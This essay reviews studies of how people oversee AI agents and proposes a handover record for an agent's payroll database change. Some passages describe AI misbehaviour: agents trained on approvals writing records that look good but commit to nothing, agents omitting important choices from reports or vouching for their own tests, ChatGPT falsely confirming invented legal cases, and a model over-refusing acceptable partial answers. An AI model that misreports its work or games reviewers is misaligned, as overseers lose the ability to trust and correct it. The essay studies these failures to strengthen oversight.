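### What changing confidence displays did for pilots

An overseer who sees a signal that varies with the quality of the current output can adjust her trust before an error does harm. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft, which can cause a stall. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw the aid's continually updated confidence.

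The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. These reversals are good evidence of temporal specificity, because the pilots changed their minds about one case while they could still affect it.

A display like this would not help the administrator if her agent reported 97% for every change.

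The form of the advice matters too. In another icing study, Sarter and colleagues compared status displays, which show a condition, with command displays, which give the pilot instructions. With either kind, pilots handled the ice better than they did without an aid when the information was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. The harm was particularly large with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

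The administrator can compare "the pay-run program reads bank details from the new table" with what she knows, because it reports a condition, whereas "apply this change now" is a command. The result for unfamiliar conditions is more worrying, because when the agent is working outside the conditions of its trial, she may also have the least knowledge to check its report against.

### Explanations, examples and sources

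Language models nearly always give supporting details with their answers. Experiments have often found that these details mainly make people more willing to agree, rather than helping them spot wrong answers.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answer questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each condition. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the researchers also highlighted the words that best supported the recommendation, accuracy was 88%, not significantly different.

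On the beer reviews and the admission questions, explanations of the recommended answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, they improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could recognise its mistakes there without help.

The AI's confidence figures helped identify its mistakes. It made eight on each set of 50 reviews, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident. Bansal and colleagues therefore tried also highlighting evidence for the other answer when confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but they still had to work out the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not rise significantly.

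*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports a small study in which 26 people thought aloud as they predicted incomes or classified biographies with an AI's help. Explanations that showed how much each feature had contributed to a prediction did not improve decisions and increased reliance on wrong predictions. Explanations that showed two similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each, reduced reliance on wrong predictions and helped people do better than either they or the AI did alone.

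The examples let people see where the AI had been wrong on similar cases and helped them judge the current case for themselves. Most participants had considerable experience with machine learning, so other users may gain less. A payroll version would show the administrator the two most similar past changes and whether each had worked. Two changes would be a tiny reference class, but she could inspect both and decide whether the resemblance mattered.

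In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with text from language models. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, along with a fictional AI system's answers. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. The table shows how often people submitted the AI's answer as their own.

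| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | +5 points |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | +3 points |

The first difference is negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10.

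People's confidence in their final answers was a poor guide to whether the AI had been right. On a seven-point scale, confidence averaged 5.6 when the AI gave a wrong answer with an explanation and sources, and 4.6 when it gave a right answer with neither. Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer had no sources, adding an explanation cut the share of people who were likely to ask one from 65% to 28%.

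People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent. One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and most of these were easy to notice in a short paragraph. A contradiction between two files in a large software change would be much harder to see.

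Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, concludes from these three studies that explanations tend to persuade, and that people are better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they have something to check. The results fit this conclusion, but people also have to do the checking. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment clicked on a source in only 22% to 28% of the cases that offered one. When sources came without an explanation, participants still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers.

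### Automation bias and rare errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. Mehrotra and colleagues trace the idea to early studies in which users of computer-based decision aids often followed clearly incorrect or irrelevant advice.

People who defer to an AI without checking its output aren't necessarily careless. Chen and colleagues describe research in which people weighed the effort of examining an explanation against the ease of deferring to the AI. Deferring to a very reliable system nearly always works. If one change in five is faulty, an administrator who reads carefully soon finds a fault. If one in 300 is faulty and she reviews 200 a month, she will come across a faulty change every six weeks on average.

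The rarity of faults also affects how a reviewer interprets a suspicious sign. Suppose an odd line of code appears in 40% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones. If 21% of all changes are faulty, a change containing the line has a 68% chance of being faulty. If only 1% are faulty, the chance is 7.5%. A reviewer who stops changes only when they are more likely faulty than sound will stop the change in the first case and pass it in the second. She will therefore miss a larger share of the faults when faults are rare, even if her skill and effort stay the same. Psychologists have found this pattern in tasks such as searching X-ray images of luggage, where people miss rare targets more often than common ones.

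To avoid this, the administrator should base her cut-off on the possible damage, as she does when deciding whether to run another check, and not on whether a fault seems likely.

Choosing less trusting reviewers may not solve the problem. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment with automation whose reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53% of its failures, while low scorers detected 19%. Lee and See suggest that highly trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but even the high scorers missed almost half of the failures.

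Suppose, with invented figures, that an improved agent's fault rate falls from 3% to 0.3%, and that reviewers become less alert and catch 30% of faults instead of 80%. Undetected faults fall from 6 to about 2 per 1,000 changes, so the company is still better off with the improved agent. But if the company assumes that reviewers still catch 80%, it will expect only 0.6. And if an unnoticed update returns the fault rate to 3%, reviewers will miss 21 faults per 1,000 changes until they become alert again.

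The company can measure the reviewers' catch rate by planting faults among the changes they review, as long as it removes any they miss before the changes go live. Planting faults also makes them less rare, which gives reviewers a reason to keep looking. The planted faults need to resemble the agent's own, or the reviewers will learn to spot only the planted kind.

Accountability may also help. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. They propose that independent auditors ask people to explain, without AI help, the AI-written work they are responsible for, and that development stop if they can't. Such audits would also test whether reviewers still have the skill to find faults. They also describe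 randomised experiments in which using AI to learn a new programming library left developers worse at understanding, reading and debugging code.

### Does a steady revert rate show that review still works?

The best evidence that review can handle a large volume of AI-written work comes from a software company whose management asked its engineers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, merged changes per developer had nearly doubled, and the company attributed about 90% of changes to AI. Yet the share of changes that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly.

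Over the same period, people reviewed less:

| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes had tripled and the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment.

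A steady share of reverts is reassuring about sudden, obvious failures. It is much weaker evidence that reviewers still catch faults, because a revert happens only if someone notices a fault and decides to undo the change. An invented example shows what the measure can miss:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty changes | 40 | 80 |
| Faults that reviewers stop | 20 | 20 |
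| Faults that someone later notices and reverts | 10 | 20 |
| Reverts as a share of proposed changes | 1% | 1% |
| Faults that remain | 10 | 40 |

In this example, reviewers stop a quarter of the faults instead of half, and four times as many faults remain in the software, but the share of reverts stays at 1%. The company's real figures also have more encouraging possible explanations. The AI tools may have made fewer mistakes as they improved, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people missed. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts and quick follow-up fixes miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and they claim only to have found evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

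Some of their results suggest that people still treated AI-written changes with more care. After the company set its target, changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. This suggests some functional specificity, since reviewers distinguished one kind of change from another, but it doesn't show that they gave more attention to the AI-written changes that were faulty.

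Elsewhere, reviewers may even focus on the wrong changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. AI-assisted changes from developers who did not own the code they were changing were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. If people who know the code less well make more mistakes, reviewers are behaving like the contrary overseer. Bodkin and colleagues report that in leading open-source AI projects, code output has grown while human reviewers write fewer comments per line.

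A human review may also depend on AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their reviews. This may help them find faults they would otherwise miss. But if the AI that summarises a change tends to miss the same faults as the agent that wrote it, the reviewer's approval adds less evidence than it appears to. The survey also found that 89% check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. This guards against false alarms, but not against faults the AI doesn't mention.

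A company could find out more by having specialists thoroughly examine two samples of changes, without telling them what the reviewers had decided. One would be a random sample of changes that reviewers approved without comment. The other would be a sample of changes that reviewers questioned, as the reviewers first saw them. If the questioned changes contained many more faults, the reviewers' doubts would be following the quality of the work. If both samples were equally faulty, the reviewers would be choosing which changes to question no better than if they had picked at random.

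## What should an AI agent hand over so that an overseer can judge its output?

Reviewers can tell which changes to question only if they receive something that differs between sound and faulty changes. The finished change may not be enough. Before proposing to move the bank details, the payroll agent might have taken 50 steps, such as searching for programs that use the old table, reading their code, building a test table and rewriting queries. A fault could have arisen at any of these steps, but the administrator sees only the result of the last one.

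Some steps may also have had effects already. If the agent changed a permission on the live server at step 12, rejecting its proposal at step 50 doesn't change the permission back. Agents also often stop along the way to ask for approval, when the overseer has only seconds to decide. Lumbroso points out that several coding agents still ask a person to allow or refuse commands whose effects nobody could realistically work out before answering.

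The problem grows when several agents work in a chain. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which one agent produces a design, another writes the code, and others review and test it. A developer who approves the code also relies on the design, even if she never reads the design again. The paper compares this to Ken Thompson's point from the 1980s that anyone who runs a program also trusts the compiler, the tool that translated it into machine code.

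### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, and that errors at different steps are independent. The chance of at least one error in $n$ steps is

$$1 - 0.99^n.$$

For 50 steps this is 39.5%. The table's last column assumes that the agent fixes nine out of ten errors before they do harm, which leaves an effective error rate of 0.1% per step.

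| Steps | Chance of an error, none repaired | Chance of an unrepaired error, 90% repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% |

The simple formula therefore greatly overestimates how often an agent fails if the agent tests its work and fixes what fails. It also overestimates failures when errors cluster. Suppose one run in 50 starts from an outdated file, and half the steps in that run go wrong. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but only 2% of runs contain an error.

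The administrator shouldn't apply the formula to the agent's 21% error rate for structural changes, because the company's trial measured finished tasks, so the rate already reflects the agent's mistakes and corrections along the way. The formula is more useful when a job is much longer than the tested ones. If a migration consists of five structural changes and their faults are independent, the chance that all five are sound is $0.79^5$, or 31%.

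Repair has limits too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes risk that merely repeats from contamination, in which an agent keeps a wrong result and reuses it, and from effects outside the system that a later repair doesn't undo. An agent can't unsend an email, for example. If the payroll agent wrongly concludes at step 3 that only one program reads the old table, the change may be faulty even if the next 47 steps are flawless. An overseer with little time should first check early findings like this one, because much of the later work depends on them.

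Many companies limit the problem by keeping runs short. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work.

### What developers inspect and what they skip

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. All but one used agents several times a week, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The interviews lasted about an hour and covered what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run.

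Developers did much of their supervising before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and split large jobs into small ones they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. When they noticed trouble during a run, some found it easier to stop and start again than to correct the agent.

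Afterwards, the developers compared the old and new code, ran tests and skimmed summaries. How closely they looked depended on the job. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. Reviewing was tiring because they hadn't written the code and had to reread everything after each correction, which could introduce changes elsewhere.

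To cope, developers used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons or a diagram for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them.

One participant shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit".

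Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, but the shortcuts aren't equally good. Tests can be strong evidence if someone other than the agent chose them. The plan is weak evidence of what the agent did, because the agent may not have followed it. Overseers who trust the agent in areas they don't know well are checking least where they are least able to notice a fault.

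The interviews record what developers say they do and don't measure how many faults they miss. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the participants mostly gave agents small tasks. Skipping live monitoring would be riskier on longer tasks, and the results would be harder to review.

### Confident reviewers and missed faults

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that caused a visible failure, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the automated checks. Participants readily identified faulty code when it failed visibly, but they often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many had run generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some found evidence of it but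 misread it.

An overseer needs a check that would give a different result if the output were faulty. Without one, she can work attentively and still learn nothing about the output. She can design such a check more easily if she knows what the agent assumed.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to provide that information. They ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, with 12 people in each. In the first, participants saw the agent's ordinary step-by-step display. When the task was to compare prices for an aquarium's annual passes, the person and agent together got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In another task, the participant believed a log that showed three items added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two.

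The researchers then compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. When people wrongly accepted an answer, they often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. But a reasonable process can include a badly executed step, which an overview of the process hides.

For the last study, they built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than people using the ordinary display. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, it suggests that a clearer record can make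 people more confident without improving their judgment to match.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. It starts from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator must take over in the rare and difficult cases. An agent also produces plans, tool calls and messages faster than anyone can read them, and it asks for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve.

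If tired overseers approve whatever is easy to skim, and developers train models on those approvals, the training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans. Such outputs make the next overseer even less likely to look closely.

This loop is a hypothesis about agents, though Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred chatbots that agreed with them. The evidence that AI use erodes skills is also early. The problem of repeated approvals is harder to dispute because it doesn't depend on a lasting loss of skill. Someone who has allowed 60 harmless commands in an afternoon has little reason to expect the next one to be harmful.

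One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Companies can also adapt, by asking users for fewer decisions. Several of the paper's remedies would help, such as having people review each logical unit of work as a batch once the agent has finished it, or having software check whatever requires no judgement.

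Other remedies help overseers make the remaining decisions well. An overseer can write down her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Companies can rotate reviewers, have them do some of the work without AI, and make sure that whoever approves a change doesn't benefit from its approval. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviews take and how often people disagree with the agent, but acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data against staff.

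### What should come with an output

Proposals for what an agent should hand over differ mainly in the mistake they are meant to prevent.

One such mistake is taking a partial answer for a complete one. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) describes a system that reviews a company purchase. The documents it is allowed to open support going ahead with caution, but a restricted annex describes an uninsured liability that should stop the deal. If the system recommends going ahead, it breaks no rule, but its answer is misleading unless it also reports that it could not see the liability documents. Tallam calls such a statement a gap report, which names the missing material and the conclusions that depend on it.

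Karnatak and colleagues require a system to state its limits in a way that tells the user what to do and still holds when the user asks a follow-up question. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT said they were. Users also have to understand what a refusal means. Karnatak and colleagues describe a research assistant that declined to answer 40% to 70% of questions when its library held about 50 reports, so its users concluded that it wasn't very capable. With more than 4,000 reports, it declined fewer than 10%, and users could then read a refusal as a sign that the evidence was lacking.

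They also demand inspectable grounds beyond citations, and point to an evaluation in which three legal research tools hallucinated answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of those answers cited real cases that didn't support the claim. They also demand that a system respect the user's knowledge, which affects what an overseer receives. In one medical benchmark, models gave more complete guidance on the same case when the question seemed to come from a physician instead of a patient. An agent that explained less to a junior administrator than to a senior one would leave the junior administrator with worse grounds for her decision.

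Lumbroso proposes that an agent state, for each consequential choice, the condition under which it would have chosen differently. This is meant to guard against reasons that sound good but commit the agent to nothing. A full record includes the options, the recommendation, the reasons, the confidence and its grounds, and the reversing condition. For example, if an agent chooses one login method over another because the product is a phone app, the condition might be "if the product becomes a website, choose the other". A reader can then check whether the product is still a phone app.

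Lumbroso also proposes a test of whether such a record is informative:

1. Give the record to a second reader who took no part in the work.
2. Describe a change to the task, and ask the reader whether the agent's choice would stay the same.
3. Run the same model afresh on the original request, once unchanged and once with the change, without showing it the record.
4. Compare its choices with the reader's prediction.

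A good record should let the reader predict which changes would alter the choice. If a prediction fails, someone has to investigate, because the record may have omitted a reason or the model may be erratic. The record describes what the choice depends on if the predictions succeed, though the choice may still be bad.

An approval can also become invalid if what was approved changes afterwards. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes tying each approval to one exact version of a file using a digest, a short code computed from the file's contents that in practice changes whenever the contents do. The approval also applies only to a particular set of rules and evidence, which must still be current. Just before the action takes effect, software checks again that nothing has changed.

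Koch also limits what each kind of evidence can establish. A unit test can't show that a person authorised a release, and a passed check doesn't cancel a failed one on the same claim. A second AI reviewer doesn't count as a separate authority just because it uses a different prompt or model.

In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) is concerned with evidence that comes from the agent under review. An agent that writes a change, its tests and the summary of the results is in effect vouching for itself. Dykstra would keep the tests, the logs and the list of unknowns outside the agent's control, and would name a person responsible for accepting what remains unknown. A company could test this arrangement by updating a piece of software unannounced and timing how long it takes for claims that relied on the old version to be flagged.

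Few of these ideas have faced a serious test:

| Proposal | Tests so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Karnatak and colleagues: limits, grounds, respect for the user's knowledge | None of the whole framework | – |
| Lumbroso: reversing conditions | Prediction test not yet run; an audit of ten conditions written in real use | All ten gave the cost of being wrong, not a condition |
| Koch: approval of one exact version | Software tests on prepared scenarios | The rules can run as code; no field study |
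| Tallam: gap reports | 72 invented tasks for AI systems | Most models rarely or never passed off a partial answer as complete |
| Dykstra: evidence outside the agent's control | None | – |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: requirements and assumptions | 12 people | Faster, no clear gain in accuracy, more confidence when wrong |

Tallam's results on whether models disclose missing evidence are encouraging. On the purchase reviews, Claude Haiku wrongly presented its answer as complete in 6 of 21 cases where important evidence was missing, and GPT-4o did so in 1 of 21. Three other models never did. But Haiku was sometimes too cautious on security incidents, refusing to answer in 21% of cases where a partial answer would have been acceptable. Each task also had only six documents, one of which mentioned that restricted material existed. Without such a mention, an agent might not know that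 a file exists and so couldn't report it missing.

Lumbroso's audit is more sobering because the people and models writing those records were trying to follow the rule. "If this is wrong, we lose a week" gives a reader nothing to check, even though it looks like a reversing condition.

Only Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured whether people caught more errors. Their interface presented the agent's own account without adding independent evidence, so their result doesn't refute the other proposals. But nobody has yet shown that any of these records makes overseers more accurate.

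### What Article 14 requires

European law will require some of this. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to that job must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
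- decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it, for example with a stop button.

Article 14 lets an overseer disregard a single output, even from a system that has passed every test. But it doesn't specify what evidence should lead her to do so, and Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically meet these demands at each decision. This power is also of little use if an action goes ahead whenever she fails to respond in time, or if her manager counts every rejection as a delay.

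These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk under the Act, but one that only reorganises a payroll database probably wouldn't be.

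### A record for the payroll change

Combining the proposals, the administrator might receive this on Thursday afternoon:

| Item | Entry | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Move 4,212 employees' bank details to a new table tonight and keep the old table | Agent |
| Exact version | Digest of the change file; database structure as of 15:40 | Approval software |
| Already done | Test table built on the copy; nothing changed on the live server | Command log |
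| Table description | Agent read the current one at 14:05 | Command log |
| Evidence | All 4,212 rows match; everyone's pay is the same to the cent on the copy | Administrator's script |
| Main choice | Tonight, not after payday, because the pay-run program already reads the new table. Wait if any other program due on Friday reads the old one | Agent |
| Not seen | Code of the bonus program (no permission) | Agent, checked against its permissions |
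| Undo | Switch back to the old table; took ten minutes on the copy | Administrator's script |
| Approval ends | At 22:00, or if the file, database or test results change | Approval software |

There is no line for the agent's confidence, because it reports 97% for every change.

The most useful entries here are the main choice and the gap. The administrator has permission to open the bonus program, which runs on Friday. She searches its code and finds that it still reads the old table. This meets the condition for waiting, so she rejects the change for tonight.

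Her test didn't reveal the problem because both tables on the copy contained the same account numbers. But after the move, new account numbers would go only into the new table. An employee who changed banks on Thursday night would have had their bonus sent to the old account.

She adds what she found to the record and asks the agent to also update the bonus program. The revised change has a different digest, so nobody can reuse an approval of the earlier version. The new record should also list every program that reads bank details and show who searched for them, because the agent's first search was incomplete.

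### Attention, and records written to please

Such a record takes perhaps five minutes to read. A structural change has a 21% risk of a fault that would lose 200 hours. The expected loss is 42 hours, so reading the record saves time if it prevents even one such fault in 500. A routine correction has a 1% risk of a fault that would lose 20 hours. The expected loss is 12 minutes, so reading the record would have to prevent more than 40% of such faults to save time. The company should store the records of routine corrections and read only a sample. If a tenth of its 200 monthly changes are structural, the administrator has about one structural record to read each working day.

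Dykstra warns that too much information, given to the wrong person at the wrong time, adds to the burden without improving security. An auditor may want the full log and a list of who approved what, but the administrator needs the entries that could change her decision. Karnatak and colleagues suggest adding friction, such as a prompt to inspect a source, only in proportion to the risk. They caution that friction can backfire if it directs people to a misleading signal, such as a badly calibrated confidence score.

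How well a system identifies its doubtful outputs can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 200 changes a month, that would be about 78 reviews for the first system and 59 for the second.

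The other objection is that an agent can learn to write records that win approval. Lumbroso concedes that an agent trained for approval will fill a box for reasons with something that merely looks like a reason, but a specific condition gives other people something to test. The company could give the agent the original payroll request again, adding that another Friday program still reads the old table. If the agent usually recommends going ahead anyway, the company should find out why before it relies on such conditions. It would need to run the test several times, because one answer could be a fluke. It could test a few records a month instead of all of them.

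An agent can also please an overseer by leaving things out. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitors can find important choices that an agent didn't point out to the user, and locate the evidence for them. An agent can instead list so many trivial gaps that nobody reads them. The company can compare the list with the agent's permissions and count how often a listed gap turned out to matter.

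Most entries in the payroll record come from logs, scripts and approval software, which the agent can't improve by writing well. It could still influence them if it can edit the log or choose the tests. The agent also still has an incentive to please reviewers if a developer trains it on every approval it receives. Mitchell and colleagues would allow approvals to guide training only if someone audits them against independent measures of how well people oversee the agent, such as how many planted errors reviewers catch.
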